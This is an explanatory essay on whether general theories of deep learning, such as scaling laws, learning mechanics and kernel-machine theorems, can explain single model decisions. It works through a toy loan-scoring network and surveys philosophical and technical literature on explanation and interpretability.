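# Can general theories of deep learning explain individual model decisions?

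## Two questions: how networks work in general, and why this model decided this case

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by working through examples, so nobody writes the rules by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers. It works better than anyone can yet explain, and people want different kinds of explanation. A researcher may ask why such networks learn at all, or why they do well on examples they weren't trained on. A person refused a loan, or an engineer looking at a wrong output, asks why this model gave this result.

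The researcher wants a general theory of how a whole class of neural networks behaves, without reference to one trained model or one input. The applicant and the engineer want to understand an individual decision, the output that one trained model gives for one input. Philosophers at the University of Bern describe two separate gaps. We lack a "theory of deep learning", since many mathematical properties of the models remain unknown, and we lack "interpretability", since humans do not understand how the models achieve their goals. A better theory would not necessarily make the models interpretable.

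### Networks and training

A network consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes for high-school seniors, uses ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a larger network, the units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

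Take a lender whose network has a single unit:

score = max(0, 2d + m − 1)

Here d is the applicant's debt and m is missed payments, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights are 2 and 1, the bias is −1, and "max(0, …)" is the ReLU. The lender reads the score as risk and refuses anyone who scores above 1. An applicant halfway up both scales scores 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and gets the loan. An applicant at the top of both, written (1, 1), scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and is refused. Real networks are vastly bigger, but this one is small enough to check every step by hand.

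The numbers 2, 1 and −1 come from training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it:

- an architecture, meaning the layout of the units;
- data, meaning examples with the correct answers attached;
- a task, which takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers;
- a learning rule, together with starting weights that the computer draws at random.

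Networks usually learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the lender's unit begins a training step with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, and the records contain a past borrower at (1, 1) with a known risk of 2. The unit gives 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the squared-error loss is (1 − 2)² = 1. Raising either weight, or the bias, would lower the loss at a rate of 2 per unit of change. With a step size of 0.1, all three numbers go up by 0.2, to 1.7, 0.7 and −0.8. The same borrower now scores 1.6, and the loss drops to 0.16. Training repeats such steps, usually over a great many examples, until the loss stops falling by much.

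The starting weights can affect the final weights. A run that began at 0.5 and 1.5 would also bring this borrower's score to 2, but it would end with most of the weight on missed payments rather than debt. With more borrowers in the data, fewer combinations of weights would work for a single unit. But large networks often have many adjustable numbers relative to the size of their training sets, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. The random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, is therefore part of how any trained model got its weights.

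Whoever runs the training can inspect all of this. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, intermediate value and loss, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity, not opacity. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network may still be unable to follow its behaviour, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data. Three numbers fully explain the lender's unit, but almost nobody would find the answer to their question in the weights of a network with millions of units.

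### What gets explained, and what does the explaining

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. If a window shatters because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is the explanans. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) applies these terms to machine learning. It splits the learning process into parts, all of which appear in the loan example, and classifies an explanation by the part it explains and the part it draws on.

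| Part | Räz's symbol | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| System in the world | S | Borrowers, and whether they repay |
| Data | D | The lender's records of past loans |
| Training procedure | O | Gradient descent from random starting weights |
| Trained model | M | One unit with weights 2 and 1 and bias −1 |
| Learned function | F | The assignment of a score to every pair (d, m) |
| Single output | ŷ | The score of 2 for the applicant (1, 1) |

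F is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and M is the machinery that produces it. If a lender built a network from two copies of the unit and averaged their scores, every applicant would get the same score as before. F would be unchanged, but M would contain twice as many weights. Someone who can only submit applications and read the scores learns about F but may learn nothing about M.

Räz writes an explanation's type as an arrow from what does the explaining to what is explained. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most for its classification, has the type M → ŷ because the trained model explains one output and the training plays no part in the explanation. The information bottleneck method aims to explain why networks do well on new examples by studying the phases they pass through in training, and its type is {M, O} → F. Someone without access to the weights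 can still feed in new data D′ and observe the outputs, which gives {D′, F} → F.

Räz uses the notation to challenge the common claim that people subject to a decision do not care about a model's inner workings. The claim conflates two kinds of explanation. These people may well not want M or O explained, but they may still want an explanation of the model's outputs that draws on M and O, since that can contain information that no amount of outside testing would reveal. An applicant who has never heard of gradient descent could reasonably want to know that the lender trained the network on records with hardly any borrowers like them.

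A general theory explains something that is not in the table. Räz uses "theoretical explanations" for accounts of an entire class of models, for instance of why deep networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on examples outside the training data. The researchers' word "global" can be confusing here. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) follows the standard usage, in which a local explanation concerns a single prediction and a global one concerns the whole model. A global explanation of the lender's unit would therefore explain only that unit, not neural networks as a class. A good theory of the class could also leave that unit's weights entirely unspecified.

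Global and local explanations are clearly connected, because anyone who knows F completely can deduce the score of every applicant, real or imagined. Räz concludes that separate explanations of particular cases would then be unnecessary. This works when F has two inputs and three numbers, but for most deep networks F is too complicated for a person to grasp, so people rely on approximations or a few chosen cases. A theory of a whole class of networks does not let us deduce one score as simply, because the theory alone does not determine which function the lender's training run produced.

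### What "why was I refused?" can mean

Emphasis alone can change what a why-question is about. Räz borrows the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there, but if it is on "apple", a good answer is that there was also pie and Adam is watching his diet. Each version contrasts what happened with a different alternative, which determines which facts are relevant. Emphasis can change the refused applicant's question in the same way.

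If we ask why a model decided a case without specifying a contrast, the answer covers the full history of the output: the input, the weights, the training run, the records behind the training, and how each of these came about. Räz doubts that reciting all this would count as an explanation, because no one could grasp it. Schuster and Boge describe the same difficulty as a trade-off between how easy an explanation is to understand and how faithful it is, meaning how correctly it reports what the model does for the input in question. The most faithful explanation of a deep learning model would be a complete description of it, which is too complex to understand, but every simplification leaves something out. How much detail to include depends on who is asking. Schuster and Boge would give more to researchers who are debugging a model than to a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

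Part of the history can be enough. The applicant may only want to know which input the lender used. Strictly speaking, this is not a why-question, but Räz counts it as a request for a partial explanation because the input helps determine the output. It can also be the most useful question. If a clerk entered m = 1 for someone who never missed a payment, the applicant can spot the error from the input without knowing the weights.

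Perhaps more often, the applicant wants to know why they were refused rather than accepted. The answer then has to separate the inputs that lead to refusal from those that lead to acceptance, and it can leave out the rest of the history. An applicant who plans to apply again may need to know only which values of d and m, close to their own, would have led the lender to accept them. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it takes the lender's model as given.

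The applicant may not want to take the model for granted. If the lender's network had computed max(0, d + m − 1), the same applicant would have scored 1, which is not above the cut-off, and would have received the loan. So the applicant could reasonably be asking why the lender used this model and not another one. For this reason Räz rejects the computer scientist Tim Miller's thesis that all explanations are contrastive. If the explanation covers only what the applicant should have done differently, nobody scrutinizes the choice of model, the choice of data, or the decision to automate lending. The open question includes all of these, but it is very hard to answer in full.

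Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. They separate a description of a model's rules from an explanation of why it has those rules, and argue that the second requires information about how people built and used the model. In credit scoring, for example, one lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to reach borrowers whom other lenders overlook. The lender's aim affects what it trains the network to predict and which data it collects. Lenders also choose how to use the predictions. In the paper's simplified example, some lenders automatically reject anyone with a predicted chance of default above 50 percent, while a local credit union sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. One institution could refuse an applicant whom the other accepts on an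 identical prediction, and nothing inside either network would explain the difference.

Beisbart and Räz add that a person with a right to an explanation may want a justification, that is, the reasons that make the decision acceptable. An explanation can be good without justifying the decision. For example, "Your score was 2 and the limit is 1" explains the refusal quite well but leaves open whether debt should count double.

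Research on users suggests that these distinctions also matter in practice. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted the explanation methods of the time by the questions they could answer. They separated *how* the system works overall from *why* it made a given prediction, *why not* another one, *what if* the input changed, and *how to be that*, meaning what must change to get a different result. Few methods covered all of these questions. In their scheme, showing how much each feature contributed answers "why", whereas a similar example with a different outcome mainly answers "why not" and "how to be that". They then used the list to interview 20 designers of AI products at IBM, so their evidence about users is secondhand.

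Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, studied 24 people whom such decisions could affect, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Participants considered either an algorithm that predicts a person's chances of employment or a health wristband for geriatric care, and could ask any questions they liked before voting on whether to adopt it. They asked 187 questions about the systems' specifications, 89 about their use, 43 about their data and 69 about their context. The context questions included 18 about the intention behind the system and 9 about whether deploying it was right at all. Only 6 questions concerned how the system would handle a particular case.

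That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants were voting on a system, and none of them had just been refused by it. Many of the technical questions also came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of sample questions, so the totals partly reflect the list. But most of the questions about which features the employment algorithm used came before anyone had seen the list, so the interest in inputs seems genuine. Participants were also interested in purposes, which no calculation on the model's inputs could explain.

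### Four views

There are four views on whether general theory can help with any of these readings. The first is that theory explains averages over many inputs and training runs, but not single decisions. Simon and colleagues themselves describe the emerging theory as mainly concerned with "coarse aggregate statistics". The second is that a decision follows from theory once someone adds the details of the case, such as the training data, the starting weights and the input. The third is that every decision needs its own local explanation, such as a counterfactual explanation or a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The fourth is that explaining a decision requires understanding the particular trained model by finding the mechanism inside it, meaning the internal parts and interactions that together produce the behaviour.

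## The view that general theory explains averages, not single decisions

Suppose a lender tests its network on 10,000 past borrowers and finds that it predicts 9,200 of them correctly. A general theory might explain that result by showing that networks of this kind, with this much training data, usually get about 92 percent right. It would not explain why the network was wrong about a particular borrower, because the figure would be the same if it had been wrong about a different 800 people. People who hold this view therefore think that even a complete explanation of the network's accuracy would not help explain why it refused a particular applicant.

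### Generalisation, optimisation and expressivity

The best-known puzzle for theorists is why large networks generalise. A large network often has enough parameters to memorise its training examples, so a statistician would expect it to do badly on new ones, yet it usually does well. Räz calls this statistical "in a double sense", because the test performance of one network is itself a statistic, and the puzzle is why good test performance is so common across networks and applications. Räz expects the explanation to be statistical too, although it may include facts about the kinds of data on which networks succeed.

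A 2016 result suggests that a general theory must refer to the data or the task. Gradient descent can fit a network to random labels. If someone shuffled a lender's repayment records, a large enough network could still memorise them, but its predictions for new applicants would be useless, even though its architecture and learning rule were unchanged. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that any theory of generalisation has to refer to what the network must learn, if not to the data itself.

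Optimisation is the question of why training succeeds at all. Gradient descent only ever moves downhill from where it starts, so it could settle in a shallow dip while much lower losses exist elsewhere. Theorists first made progress on networks without the ReLU. Take two units in a row with no biases, so that the network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If it should return its input unchanged, the squared-error loss on an input of 1 is

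loss = (uv − 1)²

The slope of the loss is 2v(uv − 1) in the direction of u and 2u(uv − 1) in the direction of v. Both slopes are zero only where uv = 1, which gives a loss of 0, or where u and v are both zero, which gives a loss of 1. Raising both weights slightly from (0, 0) lowers the loss, so that point is not a local minimum. With small steps and random starting weights, gradient descent will almost never get stuck there.

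Räz classes results like this as how-possibly explanations. They show how gradient descent could succeed, for reasons mathematicians understand, in a network much simpler than the ones people use. A how-actually explanation would show that gradient descent succeeds for the same reasons in deep networks with ReLUs. Some recent work extends the results toward such networks, but the general question remains open.

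Research on expressivity asks which functions a network could represent with suitable weights. According to one early theorem, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Räz again sees only a how-possibly explanation. The weights in the proof do not come from gradient descent, so training may never produce them, and in early versions for shallow networks, the number of weights needed grew exponentially with the size of the input. Depending on its weights, the lender's single unit can represent a function that refuses the applicant at the top of both scales or one that grants the loan, and a theorem about what the unit can represent applies equally to both.

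### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are more ambitious. In their paper, they argue that these scattered results are growing into a single theory. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In deep networks without ReLUs, for example, training picks up the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first and the weaker ones later. Other simplified networks reduce to kernel methods, which predict from similarity to stored examples.
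- Networks often become easier to describe as their size goes to infinity. With infinitely many units in each layer, a theorist can describe the whole population of units as a distribution and ignore what any one of them is doing.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws for the loss.
- Theory can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. Engineers can tune the step size on a small network and, with the right scaling rule, reuse it on a much wider one.
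- Different networks often end up behaving alike, which suggests a common cause.

One of the laws, the "edge of stability", makes a precise prediction about sharpness, a single number that summarises a network with perhaps billions of weights. The theory handles this kind of quantity best. Sharpness is the curvature of the network's loss in the most steeply curved direction. When each training step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the step size. This threshold can be derived from a simple valley in which the loss at distance x from the bottom is sx²/2, with sharpness s. The slope is sx, so one step of gradient descent moves the weight from x to (1 − ηs)x. When ηs is greater than 2, every step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it began. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is a sharpness of 20. In real networks, the valley's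 more complicated shape pushes training back towards flatter regions instead of letting it diverge.

Simon and colleagues aim for accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than strict guarantees for the worst case, and they consider a theory that follows individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless". They compare their approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and which works well for real gases. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature but does not give the position of any single molecule.

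They also accept that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning on its own. Writing down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels is very hard, which is why people train networks to do it. Some object that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and they reply that deep learning needs several sciences. Learning mechanics would be its physics, research on mechanisms its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals its psychology. On this division of labour, whether the network treated an applicant's career break as a sign of unreliability is a question outside learning mechanics.

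One of Simon and colleagues' examples fits this view less well. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This is a regularity in single outputs, so a theory that explained it might help explain individual cases. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how widely such convergence holds.

### A scaling law worked through

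The most heavily used laws in the field predict the loss of a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token in a test set, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 1 percent, the loss is 4.61. Researchers then average over all the tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla models in 2022, proposed this formula for the average:

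L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss on test text after training.
- N is the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data.
- A and a fix how much loss comes from the network's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
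- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

Researchers find the five constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to their losses. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve to a grid of their own runs at Meta, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, and to an older public grid named Farseer. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used models of 14 million to 600 million parameters in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the values from the original 2022 paper to more decimal places than that paper did.

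| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.35 | 205 | 0.283 | 16,597 | 0.435 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 1.75 | 500 | 0.34 | 710 | 0.31 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.45 | 48 | 0.27 | 110 | 0.24 |

Suppose a company plans a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, and uses the same recipe as the Meta runs. The law gives

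L = 1.75 + 500/(10⁹)^0.34 + 710/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.31 ≈ 1.75 + 0.44 + 0.45 = 2.64

If the company doubles the parameters, the predicted loss falls to 2.55, and doubling the data instead gives about the same result. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to N × D, so both options need about the same amount, and the company can choose between them on other grounds.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. Adding 1 percent to N and taking 1 percent off D leaves the cost almost unchanged, but lowers the loss by about 1 percent of a × A/N^a and raises it by about 1 percent of b × B/D^b. At the best division these two quantities are equal. Here they are 0.34 × 0.44 ≈ 0.15 and 0.31 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14, so the company knows before training the model that its plan is close to the best one.

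Videau and colleagues found that the formula missed the measured loss by an average of 0.8 percent within the range of their own runs, and by 5.2 percent on three runs with larger models and more data than the fit had covered. They attribute the larger error to the plus sign between the formula's two terms. Under the formula, doubling both N and D reduces the loss by exactly the sum of the reductions from doubling each alone, but the measured combined reduction is larger. When they raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, the average error on the three large runs dropped to 0.7 percent.

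Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a set of open models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training its largest model, with 25 billion parameters. The forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used one 300th of the computation of the training run. The stated margins of error for such forecasts deserve less trust. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95 percent intervals contained the true results only 61 percent of the time at scales beyond the fitted range.

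For now, the law is mostly a very good description of the loss curve, not an explanation of it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attempts a derivation, in which the part of the loss that training can reduce falls as computation to the power −1/6 when N and D grow together. That corresponds to a = b = 1/3. The exponents fitted to the Meta runs, 0.34 and 0.31, are close to this, but Qin and colleagues give a 95 percent interval for b of 0.40 to 0.47. The fitted exponents are also fragile. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law, b rose from 0.285 to 0.366. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

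### Why the law cannot pick out an applicant

The formula's only variables are N and D. It does not include an applicant's debt or the weights that a particular training run produced, and a better theory of its constants would not change that. Different sets of losses can also have the same average. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent in one case and 1 percent in another has an average loss of 2.65, and so does a model that gives it about 7 percent both times.

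The same thing happens with loans. Suppose one random seed gives the lender the unit max(0, 2d + m − 1), and another gives it max(0, d + 2m − 1). Ann has d = 1 and m = 0.5, Ben has d = 0.5 and m = 1, and each has a true risk of 1.25. The first unit gives Ann a score of 1.5 and Ben a score of 1, and the second reverses these scores. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1, so it turns down Ann if it uses the first unit and Ben if it uses the second. Every score is off by 0.25, so both units have an average squared error of 0.0625. They also have the same number of parameters and the same training data, so any law based only on size, data and average error treats them as identical.

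Researchers can make the averages narrower. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the overall loss can fall smoothly while performance on single tasks improves, levels off or even gets worse. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares groups of test data, using the ratio of one group's error to a baseline group's error:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

F is the computation spent on training, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ determines whether the gap narrows or widens. If a group's error started at 1.5 times the baseline and Δβ were −0.05, a hundredfold increase in computation would bring the ratio down to about 1.19. An applicant could learn from a law of this kind for lending that models make more mistakes about people like them, but not whether their own refusal was one of those mistakes.

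### Doubts about frontier models

Some critics doubt that the theory explains even the averages that matter in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object to the effort that researchers spend on curiosities such as double descent and grokking. In double descent, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and grokking occurs mostly on small artificial datasets. Jeffares and van der Schaar would still study such effects to test broad theories, but they see little value in a separate explanation for each.

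Simon and colleagues address the wider objection that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. They agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but they expect theories of its building blocks to be useful in the meantime, and they point to scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters and new learning rules. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

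Some commenters find this unsatisfying. A critic responding to the Alignment Forum essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* wants much more research on theory, but says that learning mechanics has lowered its ambition "so much as to be uninteresting" and asks for a clear new insight on the scale of relativity. The LessWrong commenter in *Quick Paper Review* doubts that the heavy mathematics was necessary, and argues that simple toy models of how networks store features have been more useful in practice.

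The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Marin's forecast shows that a general law can apply to a model with 25 billion parameters, but the team fitted that law to data rather than deriving it from a theory of training. Transferring step sizes from small networks to large ones is a better example of theory guiding practice, though Simon and colleagues concede that the theory concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain how well the method works.

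### What the lack of a theory costs

There is also an objection to keeping theory and single cases entirely apart. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that scientists can use a deep network to understand something in the world without understanding the network itself. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) accept this claim for a weak notion of understanding but reject it for a strong one, in which understanding something means being able to explain it.

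The lack of a theory of generalisation is one reason to take their side. Räz suggests that such a theory might show when networks rely on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the data but have no real connection to it. Suppose the lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because people with your debts tend to default." This explains the network's decision with a claim about borrowers. A theory of generalisation could not supply the applicant's score, but it could help establish whether the network's good record is evidence for that claim.

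## The view that a decision follows from theory plus the details of the case

A scaling law can't be used to distinguish Ann from Ben because it has no variable for either of them. Some other general theorems hold for every network of a broad kind but have variables for the training data, the weights and the input. Filling in those variables for one lender and one applicant gives that applicant's score. On the second view, this works as it does in astronomy, where the laws of motion give the date of an eclipse only after someone adds the present positions of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. Philosophers have long argued about whether deducing an event from laws also explains it, but that question arises here only if the deduction works.

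The best-known theorem of this kind comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). According to the theorem, each output of a trained network equals a starting value plus a weighted sum over the training examples, with more weight on examples similar to the input. In an interview for the University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020), Domingos concluded that deep networks are "not as unintelligible as we thought".

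### From one training step to a whole run

In the loan example, the lender's unit had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, and one training step on a past borrower at (1, 1) raised all three numbers by 0.2. Ann, with d = 1 and m = 0.5, was not in the training data, but the step still raised her score from 1.5 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.75 to 1.7 + 0.35 − 0.8 = 1.25.

We can get this rise of 0.5 another way. If the debt weight goes up slightly, Ann's score rises at a rate of 1, because her d is 1. The rate is 0.5 for the other weight and 1 for the bias. For the past borrower, all three rates are 1. Multiplying the matching rates and adding the products gives

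K = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

K measures how much a change that moves one person's score also moves the other's. The borrower's loss was falling at a rate of 2 as the borrower's score rose, the step size was 0.1, and K was 2.5, so Ann's score rose by 0.1 × 2 × 2.5 = 0.5. For an applicant at (0, 0), the unit is switched off and all the rates are zero, so this borrower's record has no effect on that applicant's score in this step.

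Domingos's proof does the same for every weight, training example and step. Here y is the score of the new input x, yᵢ is the score of training example xᵢ, and Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on that example changes with yᵢ.

1. The score changes because the weights change: dy/dt = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt).
2. Gradient descent with very small steps moves each weight against the slope of the loss: dwⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ).
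3. Putting the second line into the first and regrouping gives dy/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ) is the K of the example above, at time t.
4. Adding up the changes over the whole run gives y = y₀ − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, where y₀ is the score before training.

Kₜ is the tangent kernel, and its total over the run is the path kernel. Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel to reach the final form:

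y = y₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ)

Here aᵢ is minus the average of Lᵢ′ over the training run, weighted by how similar the two inputs were at each moment. If the network kept scoring a training example too low, aᵢ is normally positive and the example raises the scores of similar inputs. A model of this form is called a kernel machine.

The formula is easiest to check on a model with no hidden layers. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from two inputs, a constant 1 (which serves as the bias) and the applicant's debt. One past borrower, (1, 0), had no debt and repaid, so the target is 1. Another, (1, 1), had the maximum debt and defaulted, so the target is 0. The similarity of two people is the product of their first inputs plus the product of their second inputs. Because this similarity never changes during training, the length of training can be included in the formula's weights.

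If both model weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first step gives the first borrower a weight of 0.2 in the sum and leaves the second at 0. The model now scores the second borrower at 0.2 when the target is 0, so the next step pushes that borrower's weight below zero, to −0.04, while the first borrower's rises to 0.36. By the time the model fits both records, the weights have reached 2 and −1. A new applicant with a debt of 0.4 then gets:

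| Past borrower | Target | Weight | Similarity to (1, 0.4) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Score | | | | 0.6 |

The trained model computes 1 − debt, which also gives 0.6. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) confirm in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula is exact for linear regression, even with ordinary step sizes.

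### Why the kernel stays fixed only in very wide networks

In a network with several layers, the rates depend on the weights, so two applicants who count as similar at the start of training may not at the end. In 2018, the theorists who introduced the name "neural tangent kernel" found an exception. The tangent kernel keeps its initial value throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given suitable starting weights and step sizes. This would be the ideal case for the second view, because a theorist who knew the architecture, the data and the starting output could calculate any applicant's score without training the network.

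A small calculation shows why width matters. A network of n two-unit chains, each multiplying the input by its own u and then its own v, adds the chains' outputs and divides by √n. For an input of 1, the similarity of the input to itself is K = Σ(u² + v²)/n, and when gradient descent takes very small steps on this input, K² − 4y²/n stays constant, where y is the output. If K starts at 2 and training raises y from 0 to 1, K ends at √8 ≈ 2.83 with one chain, an increase of 41 percent, and at about 2.0001 with 10,000 chains. A typical weight in the wide network moves by only about 0.005, because thousands of others also contribute to the change in output, and such small movements barely affect the rates.

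Real networks are not in this regime. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the best networks perform far better than kernels fixed at random starting weights, which suggests that training changes the similarities a great deal. Researchers call this feature learning. A physics study, *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), compared the kernels from before and after training by using each to reconstruct a curve from data. The initial kernel put the curve's peak much too low and greatly understated the uncertainty. The trained network's kernel gave reasonable, if slightly cautious, uncertainties.

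The path kernel avoids this problem because it follows the similarities as they change. But computing it requires the weights from every stage of training, which are available only after the network has been trained. So for an ordinary network, the theorem takes a score the network has already produced and divides it among the training examples, rather than forecasting the score.

### Do the weights belong to the examples?

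In a standard kernel machine, a stored example has the same weight for every new input, but in Domingos's formula the weight changes with the input. Each weight aᵢ is an average that depends on how similar the example was to the new input at each moment, so Ann and Ben get different weights for the same past borrower. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence "difficult to interpret" and prefer to stop at step 4 of the proof, before the division. In their view, the proof establishes that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine at every moment.

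In the slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos replies that the weights depend on the input "only through kernels". The slides also offer a version that moves the loss rates into the kernel and gives every example a weight of −1. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object that a similar construction from 2021 is not a kernel because it makes similarity asymmetric, so one example's similarity to a second would no longer equal the second's similarity to the first.

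Classifiers usually have the same logarithmic loss as language models. For these, they treat the logarithm of the correct class's probability as the output. The loss then always changes with the output at a rate of −1, so the weights no longer depend on the new input or on the stage of training. The starting value y₀ can also differ between inputs, which they prevent by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training.

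This dispute matters less to a refused applicant than it might seem, because the contributions add up to the score whether or not the weights vary between applicants. If the weights do vary, auditors can't inspect one fixed list and apply it to everyone, as they might have hoped.

### Making the formula exact for real training

Domingos's formula assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues show that with ordinary steps, it has an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell and colleagues remove this error by following the straight line between the old and new weights in each step. They average the new input's rates along that line but keep the training examples' rates fixed at their starting values, because only those values determined the step. For a small ReLU network trained on artificial data with three classes, using 100 points along each line,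 the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they used 200 points. When they used only one point, which amounts to the earlier formula, the sum clearly differed from the network's outputs.

However, engineers rarely use plain gradient descent. They usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples and use an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to Adam and three other common methods, but only for the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. The expected output is an average over all the batches the computer might have drawn, whereas the applicant's score came from one particular sequence of batches, so this version of the theorem is closer to the first view.

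*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the actual batches from the training run. Its formula covers AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and has a separate term for this shrinkage. With 100 points per step, the formula reproduced every decision of three small networks, two for images and one for modular arithmetic. With 10 points, it matched only 75 percent of the arithmetic network's answers.

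They also applied it to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Starting from each of 37 saved versions of the model, they simulated one training step and split up the resulting change in the loss on new text. The average change was about −0.0006, and the formula reproduced it with an average error of less than a ten-thousandth of its size. However, the test concerned simulated steps and whole batches of text, and did not trace any individual output back through the 4 trillion tokens of training data.

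A full breakdown has one number for every combination of training step, weight, training example and output. For a modest network with a million weights and 10 outputs, trained for 10,000 steps on 60,000 examples, the breakdown for one new input would contain 6 quadrillion numbers. Eichin and colleagues save work by adding up terms early or skipping steps, which loses some of the detail.

### What a contribution means

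The contributions in the table above don't show how the score would change if a borrower were removed from the training data. If the lender deletes the borrower who defaulted and retrains from zero, the model only has to fit the record (1, 0), and it gives the new applicant a score of 1, not the 2.0 left by subtracting the defaulter's contribution. The first borrower's weight had reached 2 only because it had to offset the second borrower's, and without the second borrower it stops at 1. Removing the defaulter therefore raises the score by 0.4, although the defaulter's contribution was −1.4.

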